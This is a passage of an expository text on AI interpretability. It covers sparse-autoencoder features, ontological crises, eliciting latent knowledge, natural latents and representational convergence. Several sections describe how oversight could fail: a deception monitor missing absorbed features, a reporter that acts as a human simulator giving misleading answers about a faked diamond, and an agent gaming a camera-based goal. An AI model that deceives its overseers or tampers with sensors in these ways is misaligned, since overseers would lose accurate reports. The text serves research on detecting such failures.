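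2. The *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds up the results: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant that training also sets.

If every direction has length 1, training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second pushes most strengths to zero by penalizing firing. A larger λ increases the penalty.

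Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has two features, "blue" with direction (1, 0) and "square" with direction (0, 1). A text about a blue square produces x = (3, 4). Let λ = 1 and b = 0, and let the encoder's weights equal the directions, with both offsets at −0.5. The features then have strengths of 2.5 and 3.5, so x̂ = (2.5, 3.5). The squared error is 0.5 and the penalty is 6, which gives a loss of 6.5. Strengths of exactly 3 and 4 would remove the error but raise the loss to 7, so slightly understating both features gives a lower loss than representing x exactly.

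Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired at a time.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature in the largest dictionary fired most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also fired on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, even though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. When another language model rated about 1,000 of the feature's activations for consistency with the label, the strong ones scored high.

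The researchers also tested the feature's effect by *steering*, which means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the model runs. When they held this feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Golden Gate Claude*, an announcement for general readers, Anthropic said it had found "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge" among millions of others.

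Finding features with a sparse autoencoder looks like an improvement on the Othello experiments, where researchers found only the variables they had thought to probe for. Researchers did not set up the autoencoder to look for bridges, so the bridge entry in the inventory seems to have come from the model itself. There is also evidence that the feature carries information about bridges and that the model uses it. But people still chose the size of the dictionary, the strength of the sparsity penalty, and the names of the features, and they assumed that each feature is a separate direction.

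### Choosing the length of the list

A single feature in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which researchers call *feature splitting*. For example, an early study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

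Dictionaries of different sizes might be like maps of one country at different scales if splitting were the only difference between them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary provides *canonical* units, which are unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

They first compared two dictionaries for the language model GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. They measured the closeness of two features by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the larger dictionary, 657 features, or 43%, had no counterpart in the smaller one with a similarity of at least 0.7. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary generally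 improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing some information rather than describing all of it coarsely.

Larger dictionaries also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can list the six colors and shapes separately, but a larger one may list all nine combinations, because then only one feature has to fire at a time. In the blue square example, if the dictionary gains a third feature, "blue square", with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an offset of −0.5, and that feature fires alone, its strength is 4.5, the squared error is 0.25, and the loss falls from 6.5 to 4.75. The dictionary now describes the same activation with one feature instead of two.

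To look for combinations in a real dictionary, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. This autoencoder broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into items that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given such a list of items and five candidate features, a language model picked the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

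These results don't establish that "scientist" is a basic unit and "Einstein" is not, because the second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first one's directions and had its own size and limit on how many items could fire. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Similarly, Clio's users decide whether a pile of sauce packets is one object by listing what they want the robot to fetch.

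Even very large dictionaries are incomplete. The 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet may have left up to 35% of the variation in the model's activations unexplained. About 65% of the dictionary's features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### A feature that misses the word "short"

Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5, on their scale for activations, because this tended to produce interpretable features. They acknowledged that another value or a different loss function might be better. The choice of λ can affect which concepts appear. In the two-feature example, the best strengths are 3 − λ/2 for "blue" and 4 − λ/2 for "square". If λ is 7, the strength of "blue" drops to zero, and the sparse autoencoder's description of the blue square includes only "square".

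The penalty can also make a feature unreliable in a way that is hard to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that track a word's first letter. In one dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, they found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead.

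The researchers call this *feature absorption*. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions, each present with strength 1 when the model reads "short". Using two features incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the activation equally well but only has to fire at √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The word "short" always starts with S, so merging the S into the "short" feature and keeping the general feature silent loses nothing. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this, and a sparse autoencoder trained on artificial data with the same structure learned to absorb the general feature.

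They also checked that the "short" feature carried the information that the first letter was S in the real model. Deleting this feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the S direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

The model represents the fact that "short" starts with S, and a linear probe can find this in its activations. But the general feature does not activate on "short", so someone who took that feature to mean *starts with S* would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the letter. The error is in the dictionary's description of the model. This would matter a great deal for a safety monitor that relied on a single feature to detect deception, because that feature might fail to activate in exactly the cases that a more specific feature had absorbed.

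Changing the penalty did not solve the problem. Dictionaries that allowed fewer features to fire tended to have first-letter features that were rarely wrong when they fired but missed many words. Allowing more features to fire produced the opposite pattern. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released.

### The same data from a different start

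A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, and a number called the *seed* determines them. If the features belonged to the model, changing the seed should make little difference to which features the autoencoder learns.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random seed and matched each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in another. They counted a pair as shared if the two features had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of features were shared. For a much smaller model, with dictionaries of 32,768 features, 42% were shared. When they compared nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary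 appeared in none of the others.

The overlap also depended on the type of sparse autoencoder. Many researchers now replace the penalty with *TopK*, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero. TopK versions were more sensitive to the seed than versions with the penalty. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They found that a feature had on average about a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary. This isn't directly comparable with the lower figures already given, because the model and dictionary size were different and the matching rule was less strict. Most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none.

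Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio because unstable features fire less often. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable features occupied similar regions of activation space in different dictionaries. To see how this can happen, suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest similarity between a direction in one and a direction in the other is ⅔, which is below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the dictionaries count as having no features in common.

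This suggests that the region comes from the model but that how it is divided depends partly on chance. The disagreement is between descriptions of a single model, so whether different models converge on the same concepts is a separate question.

### Counting characters on a curve

The assumption that concepts are separate directions is a guess about how networks store information, like the restriction to linear maps in tests of algorithms, and it fits some quantities badly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines.

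Many documents have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will end, a model has to compute how many characters the line already contains, how wide the document's lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Humans can see these things at a glance, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens.

The researchers found ten features that are active at different character counts. For most counts, two of the ten are active. They then averaged the model's activations for every count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The ten features approximated this curve closely, with slight kinks.

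The curve is a good compromise. On a straight line, the model would have to place 1 and 150 very far apart to keep neighboring counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve also makes it easy to compare two quantities. The model has a similar curve for line width, and some of its components rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. This is how the model detects that the end of the line is near.

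A simplified curve shows how the two descriptions are related. Suppose a model places character counts from 0 to 90 on a quarter circle of radius 1, at one degree per character. A count of 30 is the point (0.87, 0.50). A dictionary with features for counts of 0, 45 and 90 needs two of them to rebuild this point, but a dictionary with a feature at 30 needs only one.

| Description | The activation for 30 characters |
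|---|---|
| Features at 0, 45 and 90 | 0.37 of the "0" feature plus 0.71 of the "45" feature |
| Features at 0, 30, 60 and 90 | 1.00 of the "30" feature |
| Position on the curve | 30 |

All three descriptions are accurate. The first two make it look as if the model has several separate concepts, when it has one quantity that varies smoothly.

The choice also affects what counts as a mistake. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the line was 42 characters long and two features were active. One seemed to fire between 35 and 55 characters, and the other between 45 and 65. The second label is false if taken literally, but this doesn't show that the model had miscounted, because the relative strengths of the two features could still indicate a count close to 42. To say that the model is wrong by five characters, for example, a researcher needs to know the position on the curve, or at least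 the features' strengths as well as their labels.

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count that the model seemed to represent by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. The experiment shows that the model uses this part of its activations, but it doesn't show that the features are false. The researchers regard the features and the curve as two views of the same thing. They prefer the curve here because the features break a fairly simple process into many pieces, which they call a "complexity tax" on the explanation.

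The researchers also found some evidence that dictionaries do not divide curves arbitrarily. Dictionaries of different sizes had counting features with very similar ranges, so the researchers call this division "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line acts as a natural anchor. There was still some splitting, as three features covered roughly 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to the width of the line.

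Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, colors and days in Llama 3.1 8B, as reported in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In principle, a dictionary can capture a curve with a small group of features that fire together everywhere on it, or with features that each fire on one stretch. Real dictionaries mixed the two and covered some stretches several times. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this helps explain why training with different seeds gives different features, since a curve can be covered in many equally good ways.

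It may also explain why steering with one feature often fails. In the quarter-circle example, suppose a researcher tries to move the count from 30 to 45 by adding 2 units of the "45" feature. The result points toward 40 but is about three times as far from the center as any point on the circle. The rest of the model has never received an activation like this, so its response is hard to predict. Moving the activation along the curve avoids this problem. When Bhalla and colleagues did this with real activations, the model's answers changed smoothly.

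### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of what the model uses. On this view, disagreement between dictionaries is no more of a problem than having both a road map and a geological map of the same place.

The study of line breaks supports this defense well. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the model with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They later realized they had been training probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They used the features to find the right ones. A dictionary can therefore help researchers correct their own inventory, even if it isn't the only possible dictionary.

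Steering results support the defense too, but they don't require a unique dictionary. Any dictionary with a direction close enough to the Golden Gate feature should produce a similar effect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that a dictionary can function well without reproducible features.

Several methods from 2026 aim to make dictionaries less arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from dictionaries trained with many different seeds, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, but Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six simple statistics from a single TopK dictionary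 predict which features will be stable. The best single predictor was how many other features point in nearby directions, and features with more of these neighbors were more stable.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that a stable list of features may still not determine how to describe an activation. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and exactly two features may fire. The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second, and also the third plus the fourth. Two encoders could therefore both describe it exactly and have no active features in common.

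Nelson and colleagues showed that this ambiguity nearly disappears if features that fire together are distinct enough. They built this condition into a new type of sparse autoencoder and also let features fire negatively, so that one feature can cover a direction and its opposite. The new autoencoder had more stable features and more accurate reconstructions than standard TopK versions.

Bhalla and colleagues instead accept the features and group them afterward, based on which ones tend to fire together and which tend to exclude each other. In artificial data, this method recovered the curves they had put in, and in a language model it found both known curves and new ones.

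These methods reduce the influence of chance, but dictionaries can agree and still be wrong, because they may all depend on the same assumption. Absorption, for example, results from the preference for sparse descriptions, which stays the same when the seed changes.

### What a feature's label supports

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can then score the label by how well a model can use it to pick out texts on which the feature fires.

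A feature with a good score may not appear in another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found one feature, labeled "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", that scored 0.865 out of 1, but its counterpart in a second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also cite work by Thomas Heap and others in which sparse autoencoders trained on models with random weights produced features with plausible labels. Such a label may describe a pattern in the text that even an untrained model passes along.

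The texts on which a feature fires most strongly can give a misleading impression of the rest. The Golden Gate feature also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that when the feature fires, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model most, and that a weak one might express low confidence or a related idea. Their argument is reasonable for someone who wants to steer the model, but it means that the label is good evidence about the text only when the feature fires strongly.

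A feature's failure to fire is even weaker evidence about what the model represents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives no general measure of how often a feature fires when its concept is present, because it is hard to collect unbiased examples of a concept. The "short" example shows that a feature with a sensible label can still miss obvious cases.

Researchers can improve a label by testing it on examples that distinguish it from other plausible labels. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a program. It did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English, which counted against the label "typing errors", and it also fired on division by zero and invalid inputs, which counted against "misspellings in code". They settled on "errors in code". When they strengthened the feature on a correct program, the model predicted an error message.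 When they suppressed it on a faulty program, the model predicted the output of a correct one.

Another possible label is "an error message is coming". Most of the examples fit both labels. An experimenter could distinguish them by testing the feature on a program that subtracts when it should add, which is wrong but runs without an error message, and on a correct program that fails because the network is down. In one test, suppressing the feature made the model rewrite the faulty program without the bug, which gives some support to the original label.

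Even a label that passes all such tests names only a concept. Chalmers notes that a system can represent a proposition as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition, with very different results. A feature for lying might fire because the model is processing text about a liar, because it represents the user as possibly lying, or because it is about to lie. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about the features for deception and power-seeking that they found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers usually label a feature by what activates it, but to tell these cases apart they have to find out how the model uses it.

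## A goal about diamonds in a changed picture of the world

People also need an inventory when they give a system a goal. If the system later replaces its model of the world, the goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). A common example is an agent whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible.

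### When the atoms disappear

A diamond is a crystal of carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* imagines an agent whose model of the world is a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's type, with 6 for carbon, and lists the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then write the agent's *utility function*, the rule that scores outcomes, to count the type-6 entries bonded to exactly four other type-6 entries.

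Suppose the agent learns quantum physics and switches to a model whose basic items are fields. This model has no type-6 entries, so applying the old rule gives a count of zero in every possible future, and the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. A person would probably say that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along and count those instead. But the rule doesn't include that instruction. It only covers models whose basic items are atoms, and many different rules agree with it about all of those models but disagree about fields, so the old goal has no definite meaning in the new model.

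Such rules could give different results for carbon-14, for example. It has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so a model without neutrons would label both as type 6. Whether a carbon-14 crystal counts as diamond depends partly on what the agent should value, which physics can't determine. The article compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a person's mental abilities.

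Restricting the agent to considering worlds made of classical atoms doesn't help. The article explains that, to account for quantum experiments, such an agent would have to suppose that its camera feed comes from a huge computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world outside the simulation, because in effect it cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms, which don't exist in our universe.

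Programmers could instead define the goal in terms of what the agent's camera shows, which doesn't depend on the model. But then the agent could satisfy the goal by putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes describing the desired objects so that the agent can match the description to objects in whatever model it learns. This is closer to what the programmers want, but they still need a rule for what counts as a match.

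### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposed a rule of this kind for *finite-state models*, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models.

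The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ that goes the other way. They don't have to be exact inverses.
2. Test how well each model can stand in for the other. For example, to predict an action's result in the new model, translate the state with φ, apply the old model's table for that action, and translate back with φ⁻¹.
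3. Adjust both maps to make the predictions as accurate as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In symbols, the maps should minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of each table. (The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's verbal description, because the sizes of the matrices in the printed formula don't match.)

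De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten runs of a simple search program, and how the map changes two possible goals.

| New cell | Old cell, according to φ | Utility if the goal was old cell 4 | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
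|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The maps can't be perfect, because one corridor is longer. If the agent is in new cell 2 and moves right, it should arrive in new cell 3. In the prediction made through the old model, φ maps new cell 2 to old cell 2, and the move leads to old cell 3. φ⁻¹ then maps old cell 3 to new cell 3 with a probability of only 0.283, and to new cell 4 with a probability of 0.715. This error adds log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, to the total. From new cell 4, the same method correctly predicts that the agent will reach new cell 5, which adds nothing to the total.

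The goal of standing in old cell 4 becomes the goal of standing at the right end of the new corridor. This seems sensible if the programmers wanted the agent at the right end. But if they chose old cell 4 because they thought there was a power socket three steps from the left end, the agent should go to new cell 4. Old cell 4 fitted both descriptions, so the utility function didn't distinguish them. The method favors the right end because the agent can sense the ends of the corridor but not distance.

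The other goal works less well. If the socket was in old cell 2, the agent now gets about half credit for standing in the middle of the corridor, where there may be no socket.

De Blanc acknowledged that the method was ad hoc and covered only one class of models. It takes too much computation for large models, and the search can get stuck on maps that no small change improves. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

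The method has a deeper problem if nothing the agent can do or see distinguishes two states. Suppose the old model has one state for a diamond in a vault and another for a perfect fake, and both produce the same readings and respond to actions in the same way. Exchanging them in both maps leaves the total error unchanged, so the method can't determine whether the new goal should be to keep the diamond or to keep the fake.

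### Two ways to answer a question about a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a similar vault. An AI system controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

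Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the misleading footage, its internal states presumably contain information about the trick. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a *reporter*, a component that reads these states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

The reporter could learn to be either a *direct translator* or a *human simulator*. A direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every position (x, y, z), the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator uses only the planned actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

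| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief carries it out in full view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief swaps it for an obvious fake | "No" | "No" |
| A thief swaps it for a fake that no viewer could detect | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, so they would use those for training. Both reporters get all of them right, so the training data don't favor the translator. If the labels contain mistakes, the data favor the simulator, because it reproduces them. The mislabeled photographs of flies raise the same problem. Here, "yes" could mean that the diamond is there or that a person would think it is.

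Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better data. In one, a person who secretly operates the vault could carry out a trick and then label it truthfully. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a human could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

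AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to predict footage may take much less computation than training assistants to explain what the network has learned. People could also adopt whatever model predicts the footage best, but that model might have no item for diamonds. They would then be in the same position as the agent whose model no longer included atoms.

Another approach is to penalize complicated reporters. This should count against the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model gets larger and less like a human's, so the simulator may eventually be simpler. Penalizing slow reporters has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues thought it might work with the right training data.

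A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage, one with the real diamond and one without. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. This reward wouldn't be enough by itself, because a reporter could get it by responding to an irrelevant difference, such as the voltage in a wire.

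These counterexamples show that each method could fail, not that it probably would. Christiano and colleagues looked for worst cases because they wanted a method that would keep working however capable AI became. They thought a predictor with a different fundamental physics was an unlikely source of trouble, and worried more about a messy model whose concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones at any level of detail. They couldn't say whether translating between models made up 5% or 50% of the remaining problem.

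### Categories that another model must contain

The problem would be easier if capable learners tended to form the same categories. A predictor would then probably have a category for diamonds, and the translator's dictionary could be short.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved that in some conditions one model's categories must be recoverable from another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or *latent*. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

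- *Mediation:* once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy:* either observable is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

For example, suppose a factory packs two cards in each box. Both cards are red or both are blue, with equal probability, and each has its own random number from 1 to 6. Let X₁ be the first card and X₂ the second. The color of the pair is a natural latent because anyone who knows the color learns nothing about one card from the other, and either card reveals the color.

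If Bob uses a different latent that also satisfies mediation, it must still determine the color. If it left open whether the pair was red or blue, Bob could infer from a red first card that the second was red too, so the cards wouldn't be independent given his latent. For example, Bob could use "the color and the first card's number", and Alice could recover the color from that. But if Alice uses the color and the first card's number while Bob uses only the color, she can't recover the number from his latent.

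Wentworth and Lorell proved that this holds in general. If both agents' latents satisfy mediation, Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of whichever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is also redundant. The result still holds approximately when these conditions are only approximately met. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The second batch almost determines which side comes up more often in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines that side to within about 0.12 bits.

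The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Suppose the factory makes mistakes and the two cards match in color only 90% of the time. Each color is still common, but no exact natural latent connects the cards. If Alice uses the first card's color as her latent and Bob uses the second's, knowing Bob's latent leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which contains one bit in total.

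Alice and Bob also have to agree on what X₁ and X₂ are, and this matters for the vault. Suppose the observables are images from two cameras, and a fake would look the same as the diamond in both. Neither image shows whether the diamond is real, so *real diamond* fails the redundancy condition. *Something that looks like a diamond* could pass it. For *real diamond* to be a natural latent, the agents would need observables that distinguish a real diamond from a fake, such as two separate tests of how the stone conducts heat.

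The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation. Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents anyway, because a natural latent is the least information that accounts for the connection between the observables, and systems often have limited storage. This expectation is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof.

### Do models converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured how much different models have in common and proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

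Their main measure compares neighbors. To compare an image model with a language model, they took pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that the image model placed closest to it, then the ten captions that the language model placed closest to the picture's own caption. The score is the average share of neighbors common to both lists.

Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more similar to those of image models. Huh and colleagues suggested that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one. They acknowledged that different sensors may limit convergence, since touch can reveal a thing's shape but not its color.

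Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later pointed out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Models with more numbers per layer get higher scores by chance. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, measured the scores again, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

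*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. The correction reduced its correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are close together but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, then tested whether the agreement about neighbors holds in larger collections. With 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, an image model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbors. With 15 million pairs, they shared 0.8%. Two image models, or two language models, still shared 35 to 62% in the larger collection.

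They give an example of what goes wrong. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The two models group cars in different but reasonable ways.

Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, agreement with image models no longer rose in line with scores on reasoning tests. They cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and others in which agreement depended on how much information the two kinds of data shared.

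Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they require different degrees of similarity. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are about the closest 1%, but ten out of 15 million are fewer than one in a million. If the number of neighbors grows in proportion to the collection, agreement stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. The drop therefore shows that the agreement covers broad categories but mostly not fine ones.

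Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction to CKA. They showed that the trend could disappear because of how the correction treats the best pair of layers. When they chose a middle layer or the last layer in advance, similarity still rose with the size of the language model. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge on overall distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) takes a third approach, separating agreement about relations from agreement about distances. According to Shi and colleagues, the paper reports convergence in *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest sets of links that connect every item. But when they measured these trees, about 88% of the links shared by an image model and a language model were between an item and its nearest neighbor, so the trees mostly duplicated the information in the neighbor scores.

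*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis can't be true or false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. Almost no two models will match if distances have to be identical, but almost any two will if any linear map is allowed and each item is represented by more numbers than there are items. The same freedom in choosing a map made it possible to match an algorithm to an untrained language model.

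The comparison that matters most for the vault is between models and people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) also reviews evidence on this. In one study, people and two AI models judged which of three objects was the odd one out, using a set of 1,854 objects. The groupings behind the models' choices were very similar to those behind people's. This is encouraging for everyday objects, but it provides little evidence about concepts a predictor might invent that people don't have.

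### Similar geometry and the same referents

A perfect match in geometry wouldn't show that two models represent the same things, but geometry can help to pair up their states. Suppose a language model places "cat" and "dog" 1 unit apart, "dog" and "truck" 4 units apart, and "cat" and "truck" 4.5 units apart. An image model has three groups of pictures, P, Q and R, with P and Q 1 unit apart, Q and R 4 units apart, and P and R 4.5 units apart. The only pairing that preserves the distances is P with "cat", Q with "dog" and R with "truck". If all three distances were equal, all six pairings would fit.

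Real models are irregular enough for this to work in small tests. Ramidi and Scharp describe experiments by Schnaus and others that matched pictures to words using only the geometry of each model. In a test with ten categories, up to 100% of the matches were correct, and a classifier based on the method got 51.1% of pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. So the objection that anything can be matched to anything is too strong. But the researchers supplied the categories on both sides, and Koepke and colleagues doubt that the method extends to realistic collections.

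A successful match also leaves the disjunction problem unsolved, as Landau and Keren argue. Suppose that some glass fakes are so good that photographers and caption writers take them for diamonds. An image model and a language model trained on their work would both group the fakes with real diamonds, and their geometries could agree exactly. If the states mean *diamond*, both models are wrong about the fakes. But the similarity score would be the same if one model's states meant *thing that looks like a diamond* and the other's meant *thing that people call a diamond*, and then both models would be right.

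Landau and Keren think the evidence fits a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistical structure behind their observations. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a geometry but reject the Platonic explanation, because all the data come from people on Earth and the common structure might reflect human brains and surroundings.

If they're right, convergence may make it easier to end up with the wrong reporter, a human simulator. A predictor that learned its categories from human data might well have a state that matches the human concept of a diamond in every case people have labeled. But that state could still track what people take to be a diamond, which is the information a human simulator needs.

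## Reports of a model's beliefs in sentences

The reporter in the diamond vault only had to answer the questions people asked it. Chalmers proposes a more ambitious tool, a *thought logging* system, which would keep a running list of the most important things an AI system believes and wants.

### What a log would contain

The logging system would take in the facts about an AI system's computations and, where they matter, its surroundings. It would produce a list of *propositional attitudes*. Each of these combines a proposition with an attitude toward it, such as believing it or having it as a goal. In Chalmers's simple example, a chess program's log has four entries:

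1. Goal: to win the game.
2. Judgment, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
3. Goal: to move the queen to f8.
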